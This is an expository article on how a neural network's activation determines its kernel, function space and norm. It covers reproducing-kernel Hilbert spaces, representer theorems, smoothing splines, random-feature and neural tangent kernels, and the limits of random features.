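# Neural Networks as Kernel Functions: How the Activation Determines a Function Space and Its Norm

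## Background: neurons, norms and kernels

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A trained network is usually described by its weights, but it can also be described by the function they produce. That function belongs to a space of functions, where a norm (a generalised length) measures its size. The activation, the simple nonlinear function inside every neuron, determines both the space and the norm. Most of the mathematics is older than deep learning and comes from approximation theory, statistics and signal processing.

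A neuron takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, forms the weighted sum w·x, subtracts a threshold b and applies the activation σ, so that its output is σ(w·x − b). The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero; its usual symbol is (t)₊. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 instead. Whatever the activation, a neuron's output changes only when x moves along the direction w. Mathematicians call a function that varies along one direction only a ridge function. A shallow network is a weighted sum of such neurons,

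f(x) = Σ a_k σ(w_k·x − b_k),

where k runs from 1 to K. The number K is the network's width, and the a_k are its output weights.

### More weights than data

Training starts from N examples, each a pair of an input x_i and a desired output y_i. Let θ stand for all D weights of the network together (a shallow network has D = K(d + 2) of them, counting thresholds), and let L(θ) be the average squared error on the examples, the training loss. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, begins at some initial θ, usually random, and repeats the step

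θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η is a small positive number that scales the step.

Fitting N examples exactly means solving the N equations f(x_i) = y_i in D unknowns, the network's weights. A shallow network of width 1,000 on ten-dimensional inputs has 12,000 weights, so fitting 500 examples leaves 11,500 degrees of freedom. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) makes this count precise for networks that depend smoothly on their weights. For almost every data set, the weights that fit exactly, if there are any, form a surface of dimension D − N. The paper also gives an example with two weights, where the loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)² is zero along the whole curve θ₁θ₂ = 1.

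The loss is the same everywhere on that surface, so the loss alone doesn't determine which weights gradient descent ends at. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that they also depend on the algorithm, the starting point, the way the weights enter the function and the path taken. This preference among equally good fits is called implicit bias. Some authors use the term only for a preference for solutions that also predict well on new inputs, but the neutral meaning is more useful because whether the preferred solution predicts well is a separate question.

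A network that fits its training data perfectly may still predict badly on new data. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on a standard image collection whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but failed on new images. The same networks, trained on the true labels, fitted those and also did well on new images. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, this result was awkward for the classical theory of learning, because an architecture flexible enough to fit noise cannot owe its good predictions to a lack of flexibility.

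The size of the weights may explain why neural networks predict well, but Zhang and colleagues found that explicit regularization was neither necessary for good prediction nor enough to ensure it. They switched three techniques on and off: weight decay, which adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights, λ‖θ‖², to the training loss; dropout, which silences random neurons during training; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. With all three off, the networks still predicted well, though slightly worse. With one or more on, they could in most cases still fit random labels closely.

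The size of the weights is also a poor measure of a function because different weights can produce the same function. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, give the example of a single ReLU neuron v(w·x)₊. Dividing v by a positive number and multiplying w by the same number leaves the function unchanged. In one dimension, the weights v = 1, w = 1 and the weights v = 0.1, w = 10 therefore give the same function, but their sums of squares are 2 and 100.01. A more sensible measure is the smallest penalty over all the weights that produce the function, which Ongie and Parhi call the representation cost. It depends only on the function, and in many cases it is a norm or a simple power of a norm.

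### Norms in the plane

A norm assigns to each element v of a vector space a size ‖v‖ that is zero only for the zero element, satisfies ‖av‖ = |a|‖v‖ for every scalar a, and obeys the triangle inequality ‖u + v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖. A Banach space is a vector space with a norm in which every sequence whose terms become arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. A Hilbert space is a Banach space whose norm comes from an inner product, ‖v‖ = √⟨v, v⟩. The inner product also defines angles, and most proofs about Hilbert spaces use right angles. The elements of these spaces can be lists of numbers or functions.

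The l2 norm of a point (u, v) in the plane is its ordinary length, √(u² + v²), which comes from the dot product. The l1 norm, |u| + |v|, does not come from any inner product. Any norm that comes from an inner product satisfies ‖p + q‖² + ‖p − q‖² = 2‖p‖² + 2‖q‖², but with the l1 norm, p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1) give 8 on the left and 4 on the right.

Now suppose that a single data point imposes the condition u + 2v = 2. Infinitely many pairs (u, v) satisfy it, just as infinitely many weights fit a small data set. The pair with the smallest l2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), where a circle growing from the origin first touches the line. For the l1 norm, the growing shape is a diamond with its corners on the axes, and it first touches the line at the corner (0, 1), where one coordinate is zero. Similarly, in any number of dimensions, with N linear conditions, at least one of the points of smallest l1 norm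 has at most N non-zero entries. A solution with few non-zero entries is called sparse. Minimizing the l2 norm instead spreads the solution over all coordinates.

Sparsity has a cost in uniqueness. If the condition is u + v = 1, a whole edge of the diamond lies on the line, and every point from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has l1 norm 1. Unser (2019), in *A unifying representer theorem for inverse problems and machine learning*, treats the difference as one of strict convexity. A norm is strictly convex if the straight segment between any two different points of norm 1 runs inside the unit ball, as it does for a circle and does not along the edge of a diamond. Under a strictly convex norm the smallest solution is unique. Without strict convexity there is in general a convex set of equally small solutions, and the sparse ones sit at its corners. (Michael Unser, who works on biomedical imaging at EPFL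 in Lausanne, came to neural networks from this kind of signal-reconstruction problem.)

### Reproducing-kernel Hilbert spaces

To use a norm on functions in the same way, we need each function to have a definite value f(x) at every data point, and functions that are close in norm to have close values there. Many spaces lack these properties. In L², the Hilbert space of square-integrable functions, two functions that differ at one point count as the same function, so the value at a point is not defined. Continuous functions with the norm max |f(x)| have well-defined values, but that norm does not come from an inner product. *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels* (Rosasco, 2025) uses these two cases to distinguish the spaces that kernel methods need.

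A reproducing-kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is a Hilbert space of functions in which every point x has a constant C_x such that |f(x)| ≤ C_x ‖f‖ for all f in the space. A classical theorem of Riesz turns this bound into a formula. Any continuous linear map from a Hilbert space to the real numbers is the inner product with some fixed element, and "take the value at x" is such a map. So the space contains a function k_x with

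f(x) = ⟨k_x, f⟩ for every f in the space.

This is the reproducing property. The reproducing kernel is the function k(x, x′) = ⟨k_x, k_x′⟩, which equals k_x(x′). It is symmetric, and √k(x, x) can serve as the constant C_x. For any points x_i and coefficients c_i, the double sum Σ c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is the squared norm of Σ c_i k_(x_i), so it is never negative. A symmetric function of two inputs for which this sum is never negative is called positive definite.

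Conversely, by the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, every symmetric positive definite function is the reproducing kernel of exactly one RKHS. This space consists of all finite sums Σ a_j k(·, x_j), with squared norm Σ a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j), together with their limits in this norm. Choosing a kernel therefore determines both a function space and its norm. The kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′ gives the linear functions w·x with norm ‖w‖. The Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) gives very smooth functions, with a norm that penalises high frequencies exponentially.

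Rosasco also constructs an RKHS from features, the approach closest to neural networks. Let Φ be any map from inputs into a Hilbert space. The functions f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ form an RKHS with kernel ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩. The norm of f is the smallest ‖w‖ that produces it, so it is a representation cost with an l2 penalty. A layer of hidden neurons with fixed random weights is one such feature map.

Kernel ridge regression puts the norm to work. It looks for the function in the RKHS that minimises

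(1/N) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖²

with λ > 0. The search covers a space that usually has infinitely many dimensions, yet the answer has only N unknown numbers in it:

f(x) = Σ c_i k(x, x_i), with c = (K + NλI)⁻¹ y,

where K here is the N × N matrix of values k(x_i, x_j), I is the identity matrix and y is the list of outputs. With a single example the formula reduces to f(x) = y₁ k(x, x₁)/(k(x₁, x₁) + λ), a bump of fixed shape centred on the data point. If k(x₁, x₁) = 1 and λ = 0.1, the curve reaches about 91% of the target value. As λ shrinks to zero (and provided the matrix is invertible) the solution becomes the function of smallest norm among all those that fit the data exactly, so the puzzle of too many solutions has a definite answer here.

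The finite form is the classical representer theorem, which *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (2020) credits to work from 1971 on by Kimeldorf and Wahba and others. To prove it, we write any candidate f as g + h, where g is a linear combination of the kernels k_(x_i) at the data points and h is perpendicular to all of them. By the reproducing property, h(x_i) = ⟨k_(x_i), h⟩ = 0, so h has no effect on the fit. But ‖f‖² = ‖g‖² + ‖h‖² by Pythagoras, so h can only raise the penalty, and the best choice is h = 0. The proof doesn't use the squared error, so the theorem holds for any loss that depends on f only through its values at the data.

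The inputs alone therefore determine the N building blocks, and the outputs y_i affect only how much of each to use. In ridge regression, the solution depends linearly on the outputs. A kernel method cannot adapt the shape of its building blocks to the outputs. In more recent work, the term "representer theorem" covers any result that writes the solutions of such a problem as a finite combination of known pieces, even when the choice of pieces depends on the outputs.

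### The cubic smoothing spline

The oldest widely used example involves no explicit kernel at first sight. Given points (x_i, y_i) on an interval, the cubic smoothing spline is the function f that minimises

Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx.

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the curve bends, so a larger λ gives a curve that bends less but fits the data less closely. As λ grows, the curve approaches the ordinary least-squares line, and as λ goes to zero, it approaches a smooth curve through every data point.

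The penalty is zero for every straight line. It is the square of a seminorm, which has all the properties of a norm except that it can vanish for elements other than zero, and the straight lines are its null space. Heckman (2011), in *The theory and application of penalized methods*, handles this by splitting the function space in two. The straight lines go in free of charge. The remaining functions form an RKHS with norm √∫(f″)², and the argument about perpendicular parts applies to them as before. On the interval from 0 to 1 the solution is

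f(x) = α₁ + α₂x + Σ β_j R(x, x_j), where R(s, t) = ∫ (s − u)₊ (t − u)₊ du,

with u running from 0 to 1. For s below t the integral equals s²t/2 − s³/6, and for s above t it is a straight line in s. Each data point therefore contributes a curve that is cubic on its left and straight on its right, and their sum is a chain of cubic pieces that join smoothly at the data.

The choice of which functions go unpenalized matters in practice. Heckman describes data on melanoma among men in Connecticut from 1936 to 1972, which show a rising trend with a roughly periodic swing. The cubic smoothing spline tracked the data fairly well but flattened the swing a little. Heckman and Ramsay then replaced f″ in the penalty with f⁗ + ω²f″ and set ω = 0.58. The null space of the new operator contains straight lines as well as sine and cosine waves with a period of about eleven years, so the estimate could follow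 the cycle without being penalized, and the flattening disappeared.

### Measures in place of lists of weights

The l1 norm also has a counterpart for functions, and it needs a way to describe networks of unlimited width. Picture the set of all possible neurons as a space in which each point is a pair (w, b). A shallow network places the amount a_k, positive or negative, at the point (w_k, b_k). A signed measure generalises this picture: it assigns a positive or negative amount to each region of the space, and the amounts of separate regions add up. The mass may sit at isolated points or spread out continuously. With a signed measure μ the network becomes an integral,

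f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x − b) dμ(w, b),

and a network of finite width is the special case in which μ consists of K point masses.

The total variation of μ is its total mass counted without sign. For K point masses at different places, it is Σ |a_k|, the l1 norm of the output weights. For example, masses of 3 and −2 have total variation 5, although they add up to 1. For a spread-out measure with density a(w, b), it is the integral of |a(w, b)|. In general, the total variation is the supremum of ∫ φ dμ over continuous functions φ that take values between −1 and 1 and tend to zero at infinity. In the example, a φ that equals 1 at the positive mass and −1 at the negative one reaches the supremum.

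Measures over neurons can represent limits of finite networks that no finite network can represent. Suppose a one-dimensional network has K ReLU neurons, with thresholds spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and output weights of 1/K. As K grows, its output approaches ∫₀¹ (x − b)₊ db, which is x²/2 for x between 0 and 1. No finite ReLU network equals that curve, because such networks are piecewise linear, but the uniform probability measure over thresholds from 0 to 1 gives it exactly. The total variation is 1 for every K and in the limit.

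Total variation is useful only when the neurons have a common scale, for example ‖w‖ = 1, because with ReLU one can halve every a_k and double every w_k and b_k, which halves the total variation without changing f. Different measures can also produce the same function, so the variation norm of a function is the smallest total variation among the measures that produce it. Like the l1 norm in the plane, this norm does not come from an inner product. The resulting space is a reproducing-kernel Banach space, in which f(x) still depends continuously on f at each point x.

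### Three meanings of "kernel"

The literature on these spaces uses the word "kernel" for more than one kind of object. In an RKHS, a kernel is a symmetric, positive definite function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity between two inputs. Ongie and Parhi also use the word for a function κ(x, ξ) of an input x and a parameter ξ, such as a neuron, where ξ = (w, b) and κ(x, ξ) = σ(w·x − b). Symmetry is not defined for this kernel, because x has d coordinates and (w, b) has d + 1, and the kernel does not have to satisfy any positivity condition.

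The remaining meaning comes from differential equations and signal processing. A Green's function of a linear operator L, such as "take the second derivative", is a function ρ for which Lρ is a unit impulse, meaning one unit of mass concentrated at a single point. Engineers would call ρ the impulse response of the system that undoes L. The ReLU is a Green's function of the second derivative because (t − u)₊ has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at t = u, which makes the second derivative an impulse at u and zero elsewhere. In *From Kernel Methods to Neural Networks*, Unser (2022) starts from an operator and obtains the activation from it.

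All three objects appear in the spline formula. As a function of t, (t − u)₊ is the Green's function of the second derivative for an impulse at u. As a function of both t and u, it is a ReLU neuron with input t and threshold u. R(s, t) is the integral over u of the product of two such neurons, with inputs s and t, and is a similarity between those inputs. Integrating the product over the neurons' shared parameters converts a kernel of the neuron type into one of the similarity type.

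## Frozen random neurons: the Hilbert space of an activation

Suppose a computer draws the hidden weights w_k and thresholds b_k of a shallow network at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output weights a_k. The network is

f(x) = (1/√K) Σ a_k σ(w_k·x − b_k),

where the factor 1/√K keeps the output at a stable size as the width K grows. The frozen hidden layer is a feature map, and its kernel is

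k_K(x, x′) = (1/K) Σ σ(w_k·x − b_k) σ(w_k·x′ − b_k).

Since the squared RKHS norm is the smallest Σ a_k² that produces f, ridge regression on the output weights is exactly kernel ridge regression with the kernel k_K. As K grows, the average over random neurons approaches an expectation:

k(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x − b) σ(w·x′ − b)].

This is the random-feature kernel of the activation σ. Rahimi and Recht proposed sampling such kernels in 2007 as a substitute for full kernel methods that takes less computation. Many papers call k the neural network Gaussian process kernel, because a very wide network with random output weights is a random function whose values at x and x′ have covariance k(x, x′).

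In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the Hilbert space consists of the functions f(x) = E[a(w, b) σ(w·x − b)], and the squared norm of f is the smallest E[a²] among all functions a that produce f. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) compares Hilbert norms with the variation norm, which is the smallest E|a| instead.

### The ReLU kernel by hand

With the ReLU, no thresholds and standard Gaussian weights, the expectation takes a few lines. Let x and x′ be unit vectors at an angle θ between 0 and π. Only the part of w in the plane of x and x′ matters. In that plane w has a length r and a direction φ, measured from x, so that w·x = r cos φ and w·x′ = r cos(φ − θ). Both are positive when φ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, an arc of length π − θ. Outside this arc at least one output is zero, and so is the product. Hence

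k = (1/2π) · ∫ r³ e^(−r²/2) dr · ∫ cos φ cos(φ − θ) dφ.

The integral over r equals 2. The integral over the arc equals (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2, because cos φ cos(φ − θ) is the average of cos θ and cos(2φ − θ). The result is

k(θ) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π).

For inputs of length 1, the kernel is 1/2 when they are identical, 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 when they are at 90 degrees, and 0 when they are opposite, since no ReLU neuron without a threshold is active at both x and −x. For inputs of other lengths, the value is multiplied by ‖x‖‖x′‖. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, credit the formula to Cho and Saul (2009) and double it, so that identical inputs of length 1 give 1.

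With a single training example, y₁ = 1 at the unit vector x₁, and no penalty, kernel regression on the sphere predicts k(θ)/k(0) at an angle θ from x₁. The prediction is 1 at x₁, about 0.32 at right angles to it and 0 at the opposite point.

Without thresholds, the space for the ReLU contains no odd functions except linear ones. This is because (t)₊ = t/2 + |t|/2, where t/2 contributes only linear functions of x and |t|/2 contributes only even functions, those with f(−x) = f(x). A network without thresholds therefore can't fit x₁³ on the sphere any better than the best linear approximation does, however many neurons it has. Adding random thresholds removes this restriction.

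Two different activations can share a kernel, and therefore a Hilbert space. For inputs of length 1 and no thresholds, Bietti and Bach expand the activation in Hermite polynomials h_i, which are orthonormal under the Gaussian distribution. If σ = Σ α_i h_i, then k(x, x′) = Σ α_i² (x·x′)^i. The kernel depends only on the squares of the coefficients, so flipping the sign of any nonzero α_i gives a different activation with the same kernel.

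### Training all the weights: the tangent kernel

Ordinary training also changes the hidden weights. Let W be the list of all the network's weights and W₀ its value at the start. For W near W₀, the first-order approximation is

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + (W − W₀)·∇f(x; W₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in W, so it defines another kernel method, whose features are the entries of ∇f(x; W₀). Its kernel, in the limit of infinite width, is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018.

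A rough estimate shows why the approximation improves with width. If every neuron's weights move by an amount δ in the direction that reduces the loss, the output changes by about K·δ/√K = √K·δ, so δ ≈ 1/√K is enough to change the output by an ordinary amount. The error of the linear approximation is then about K·δ²/√K = 1/√K, which vanishes as K grows. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, summarise a series of proofs that, above a width that depends on the number of examples and the dimension, gradient descent converges exponentially fast and the change in the function stays close to the linear model. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training.

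For a shallow network without thresholds, whose output weights start at random with variance 1, the tangent kernel is

E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)] + (x·x′) E[σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′)].

The output weights contribute the random-feature kernel, and the hidden weights contribute the term with the derivative σ′. (Ghorbani and colleagues reserve the name "neural tangent" for the hidden-weight term.) For the ReLU, σ′ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so the expectation of the product is the probability that a neuron is active at both inputs, (π − θ)/(2π). On unit vectors the tangent kernel is therefore

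(sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ)/(2π),

with values 1, 0.159 and 0 at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. Close to θ = 0 it falls like 1 − θ/(2π), which gives it a sharp peak. The random-feature kernel has a rounded top there, 1/2 − θ²/4.

### Which solution gradient descent reaches

Take any model that is linear in its weights,

f(x) = f₀(x) + (W − W₀)·φ(x),

where f₀ is the function at the start and φ(x) is the feature vector of x. Both a network with frozen hidden neurons and a linearised network have this form. Let r_i = f(x_i) − y_i be the errors on the data. The gradient of the loss (1/N) Σ r_i² is (2/N) Σ r_i φ(x_i), so each step of gradient descent moves W by a combination of the vectors φ(x_1), …, φ(x_N). However long training lasts, W − W₀ stays in the span of these N vectors.

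Suppose training converges to weights W* that fit the data exactly, and let V be any other weights that fit. Both produce the same outputs at the data, so (V − W*)·φ(x_i) = 0 for every i. Hence V − W* is perpendicular to the span, and in particular to W* − W₀. By Pythagoras,

‖V − W₀‖² = ‖V − W*‖² + ‖W* − W₀‖².

So W* is the exact fit closest to the starting weights. The same is true of the functions, because the RKHS norm is a representation cost. If some other fitting function were closer to f₀ in this norm than the function f* that training reaches, it would come from fitting weights closer to W₀ than W*, and there are none. Gradient descent therefore ends at the interpolant that minimises ‖f − f₀‖ in the RKHS:

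f*(x) = f₀(x) + Σ c_i k(x, x_i), with c = G⁻¹(y − f₀),

where k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), G is the N × N matrix of values k(x_i, x_j), and f₀ in the formula for c stands for the list of starting outputs at the data. Convergence is certain if G is invertible and the learning rate η is below N divided by the largest eigenvalue of G. The part of the error that lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ημ/N per step, so training is slow in directions where μ is small.

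The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. For the condition u + 2v = 2 in the plane, it reaches the smallest solution, (0.4, 0.8), from the origin, but (1.2, 0.4) from (1, 0). If the output weights start at zero, then f₀ = 0 and training reaches the interpolant of smallest norm. If they start at random, f₀ is a random function, which training corrects at the data points but only partly elsewhere.

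### The kink determines the smoothness

On a sphere these kernels depend only on the angle between the inputs, and the spherical harmonics diagonalise all of them. These harmonics are polynomials analogous to sine and cosine waves, with their degree l as the frequency. A harmonic of degree l with coefficient α adds α²/μ_l to the squared RKHS norm, where μ_l is the kernel's eigenvalue at that degree. If the eigenvalues fall quickly, high frequencies add a lot to the norm and the space contains only smooth functions. When μ_l falls like l^(−2q), the space is the Sobolev space of order q, roughly the functions whose derivatives up to order q are square-integrable (q can be a fraction).

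Bietti and Bach proved that the rate of decay depends only on the kernel's behaviour at angles near 0 and 180 degrees. The ReLU kernel is a good example. For small θ of either sign,

k(θ) ≈ 1/2 − θ²/4 + |θ|³/(6π).

The θ² term is smooth, but the |θ|³ term, which comes from the kink, has a third derivative that jumps at zero. When x and x′ are a small angle θ apart, a fraction |θ|/π of the random neurons have their kink between them. For each of these neurons, the product of the two outputs differs by order θ² from the product without a kink, so the total difference is of order |θ|³. The step function jumps from 0 to 1, so its products differ by order 1 and its kernel contains a |θ| term. An activation without kinks or jumps produces only smooth terms.

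On a sphere whose surface has dimension m (m = 2 for the ordinary sphere), a term |θ|^(2ν) makes the eigenvalues fall like l^(−m−2ν), which gives a Sobolev space of order m/2 + ν. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2026) extended the result from powers of the ReLU to almost any activation that is infinitely smooth except at zero. Let s be the order of the lowest derivative that jumps at zero. The ReLU has s = 1, as does SELU, a scaled variant with an exponential curve on the negative side. The exponential linear unit (ELU), which in its usual form equals t for positive t and e^t − 1 for negative t, has s = 2. For a shallow network with random thresholds, the spaces are as follows.

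| Activation | s | Random-feature space | Tangent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step function | 0 | Sobolev, order m/2 + 1/2 | not defined |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU | 1 | Sobolev, order m/2 + 3/2 | Sobolev, order m/2 + 1/2 |
| ELU (usual form) | 2 | Sobolev, order m/2 + 5/2 | Sobolev, order m/2 + 3/2 |
| Power (t)₊^p | p | Sobolev, order m/2 + p + 1/2 | Sobolev, order m/2 + p − 1/2 |
| Sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU | none | inside every Sobolev space | inside every Sobolev space |
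| Polynomial of degree p | none | polynomials of degree at most p | polynomials of degree at most p |

The tangent kernel contains the derivative of the activation, which is one order less smooth, so the kernel's space is one order rougher too. Only the activation's behaviour at zero matters here, so ELU gives the same space as the quadratic (t)₊² even though it grows linearly. GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of the ReLU, give spaces that contain every polynomial and can approximate any continuous function on the sphere, although every function in them is infinitely differentiable.

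The starting function f₀ can be rougher than any function in the tangent space. For the ReLU on the ordinary sphere, Holzmüller and Schölpple show that an infinitely wide random network belongs to every Sobolev space of order below 3/2 but not to the space of order 3/2, which is the tangent space. Training a wide network therefore also has to cancel f₀.

Adding hidden layers changes the function space little. Bietti and Bach write the ReLU kernel in their scaling as κ(1 − t) ≈ 1 − t + c·t^(3/2), where t = 1 − cos θ and c is a constant. In the limit of infinite width, a network with random weights and two hidden layers has the kernel κ(κ(·)), which is about 1 − t + 2c·t^(3/2). The constant doubles, but the exponent and the Sobolev space stay the same. They proved that the tangent kernel's Sobolev space also stays the same at every depth, apart from the restriction to even and odd functions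 in shallow networks without thresholds. Holzmüller and Schölpple found that the same holds for every activation with finite s of at least 1.

Depth does change the function space for some activations. With the step function, the exponent of t halves with each layer, from 1/2 to 1/4 and so on, so deeper kernels have spaces with rougher functions. With a polynomial activation of degree p, h hidden layers give all polynomials of degree up to p^h, so a squaring activation with three hidden layers reaches degree 8. For the sigmoid and other infinitely smooth activations, we don't yet know how the spaces at different depths compare. Even where the spaces are the same, their norms agree only up to constant factors, so a deep and a shallow kernel can make different predictions from the same small data set.

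### From cubic splines to a penalty on frequencies

For a single input, the Hilbert norm is a familiar object. Write a very wide ReLU network as f(x) = ∫ a(b) (x − b)₊ p(b) db, where p is the density of the random kinks along the line. Differentiating twice gives f″(x) = a(x) p(x), so the squared norm is

E[a²] = ∫ a(b)² p(b) db = ∫ f″(x)²/p(x) dx.

If the kinks are spread evenly over an interval, p is constant and this is the penalty of the cubic smoothing spline. If there are half as many kinks in some region, curvature there costs twice as much. (The calculation leaves aside the cost of straight lines, which neurons with kinks outside the data can supply.)

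Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, showed that gradient descent in the kernel regime gives smooth interpolants that minimise curvature. With a uniform initialisation, these are cubic splines. When the hidden weights move substantially, training favours linear splines with kinks that cluster at the data points. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) also derived a cubic spline in the kernel regime. It attributed this to the kinks hardly moving during training while the changes of slope at the kinks move a lot, which spreads the curvature over many neurons. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, extended the description to several inputs. There the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives along all axes, replaces the second derivative, and the penalty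 includes the Radon transform, which maps a function to its integrals over all hyperplanes.

Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2025), in *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning*, generalised this to other activations and translated it into frequencies. If neurons cover all directions and thresholds uniformly, the squared norm of f is, up to a constant,

∫ |ω|^(d−1) · |f̂(ω)|² / |σ̂(|ω|)|² dω,

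where f̂ and σ̂ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the activation. The factor |ω|^(d−1) comes from the architecture and 1/|σ̂|² from the activation. For the step function, the activation's factor is |ω|², and for the ReLU it is |ω|⁴. For the sigmoid it grows exponentially. For sin(πt)/(πt), the sinc function, it is infinite above a cutoff, so the space contains no higher frequencies at all.

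With the ReLU, the whole penalty is |ω|^(d+3). In one dimension that is |ω|⁴, the penalty of the cubic spline again. In d dimensions it corresponds to a Sobolev space of order (d + 3)/2, the order Holzmüller and Schölpple found on a sphere with a d-dimensional surface. Here, too, the kernel does not fully determine the activation. The step function and log|t| have the same factor up to a constant, because the penalty depends on the magnitude of σ̂ but not its phase.

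Sahs and colleagues use the formula to ask whether the norm discourages a "bed of nails", a function that has a narrow spike at each data point and is zero elsewhere. The plain penalty ∫ f² favours narrower spikes, since halving a spike's width divides the penalty by 2^d. Halving the width multiplies the ReLU penalty by 8 and the step-function penalty by 2, in any dimension. These factors rely on uniform coverage, which is an idealisation because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite range of thresholds. For a realistic initialisation, the penalty is weighted by the inverse of the neuron density, like the factor 1/p in one dimension, and no longer separates neatly by frequency.

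To test the minimum-norm description, Sahs and colleagues drew 20 random points from a three-dimensional cube and trained networks of 20,000 neurons to predict the third coordinate from the other two. They froze the hidden layer and started the output weights at zero. For each of sixteen activations, they also solved the minimum-norm problem with a convex optimiser at the same training error. The trained network and this solution differed on average by 1% to 7% of the largest output (5.5% for the ReLU). The researchers trained the networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately. Adam's steps can leave the span of the feature vectors, so the proof for gradient descent does not cover them and the match need not become exact.

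The activation had a large effect on predictions. Sahs and colleagues used the convex optimiser to fit five two-dimensional targets, and no activation was best on all of them. On a smooth circular wave, the sigmoid's test error was 0.000025, about a hundred times smaller than the ReLU's 0.0027. On a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a disc, the sigmoid's error was 5.9 and the ReLU's was 0.020. On a sum of sharp peaks, the sigmoid's error was about 2,800 and the ReLU's was 0.0005. For the sigmoid on these last two functions, the optimiser also failed to reach the intended training error, so part of the test error may be numerical.

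Sahs and colleagues also trained networks whose hidden weights could change. The hyperplanes on which a neuron's input w·x − b is zero gathered in clusters, and in ReLU networks some of them became pinned to data points. With 200 hidden neurons on the MNIST handwritten-digit images, the clusters formed early in training. When they froze the hidden layer after two passes through the data, the training loss of the ReLU and sigmoid networks was no worse than with full training. Training the hidden layer briefly can apparently give most of the benefit of training it throughout.

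### Why a single neuron is out of reach

A single ReLU neuron has a kink along a hyperplane, so it belongs only to Sobolev spaces of order below 3/2. The random-feature space, which comes from averaging ReLU neurons, has order m/2 + 3/2, and the tangent space has order m/2 + 1/2. The neuron is therefore never in the random-feature space, and it is outside the tangent space when the sphere's surface has at least two dimensions.

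The formula f(x) = E[a(w, b) σ(w·x − b)] also shows why a single neuron has a large norm in the Hilbert space but a small variation norm. To reproduce one neuron, a would have to be zero everywhere except at a single point. Suppose instead that a equals 1/p on the fraction p of random neurons closest to the target and zero on the rest. Then E[a²] = 1/p. In 20 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in a million lies within 30 degrees of a given direction, so even a crude approximation of the neuron has a squared norm above a million. E|a| equals 1 whatever p is, so the variation norm stays small.

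Functions outside the space can still be close to functions inside it, so in practice we need to know how many random neurons a good approximation requires. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, begin with a simple target, the linear function w*·x with ‖w*‖ = 1 in input dimension d. With r ≤ d/2 linear features in random directions, the squared error is at least 1/4 with high probability, because a random subspace of half the dimension nearly always fails to capture a large part of w*.

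The lower bound for a ReLU neuron uses Gaussian inputs and the target (w*·x + b*)₊ with ‖w*‖ = d³ and a suitable b*. If a combination Σ u_i f_i(x) of r random features has squared error at most 1/50, then r times the largest |u_i| is at least exp(cd)/(200d⁴) for some constant c > 0. So either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with the dimension d. The bound holds for every direction of w* when the features begin with a random linear map, as in any network with random weights. For arbitrary features drawn from a fixed distribution, including those of kernel methods, it holds for at least one w*.

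The proof uses a zigzag function ψ(w·x) that oscillates quickly along the direction w. For a random w, this function has almost no correlation with any fixed function, so a combination of fixed features with moderate weights can't approximate it. But ψ is a sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons. If the features could approximate all these neurons well, they could approximate ψ, so there must be at least one neuron they can't approximate well.

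The theorem's target neuron has ‖w*‖ = d³, so its outputs are very large. Scaling a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so a squared error of 1/50 on this target corresponds to 1/(50d⁶) for a neuron with weights of length 1. The exponential bound therefore applies to high-accuracy approximation. It also constrains only the product of the number of features and the size of their weights, though Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that it holds for the number of features alone.

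Ghorbani and colleagues prove a complementary result for a fixed accuracy, unit weights and inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere. If the number K of random neurons lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with a small margin at both ends, the random-feature model fits the polynomial part of the target up to degree ℓ and none of the rest. The hidden-weight part of the tangent model reaches degree ℓ + 1, with d times as many parameters. The random-feature rule also holds for kernel ridge regression, with the number of examples in place of K, even for the tangent kernels of deep fully connected networks. For example, any such method needs close to d³ examples to beat a constant prediction on x₁³ − 3x₁.

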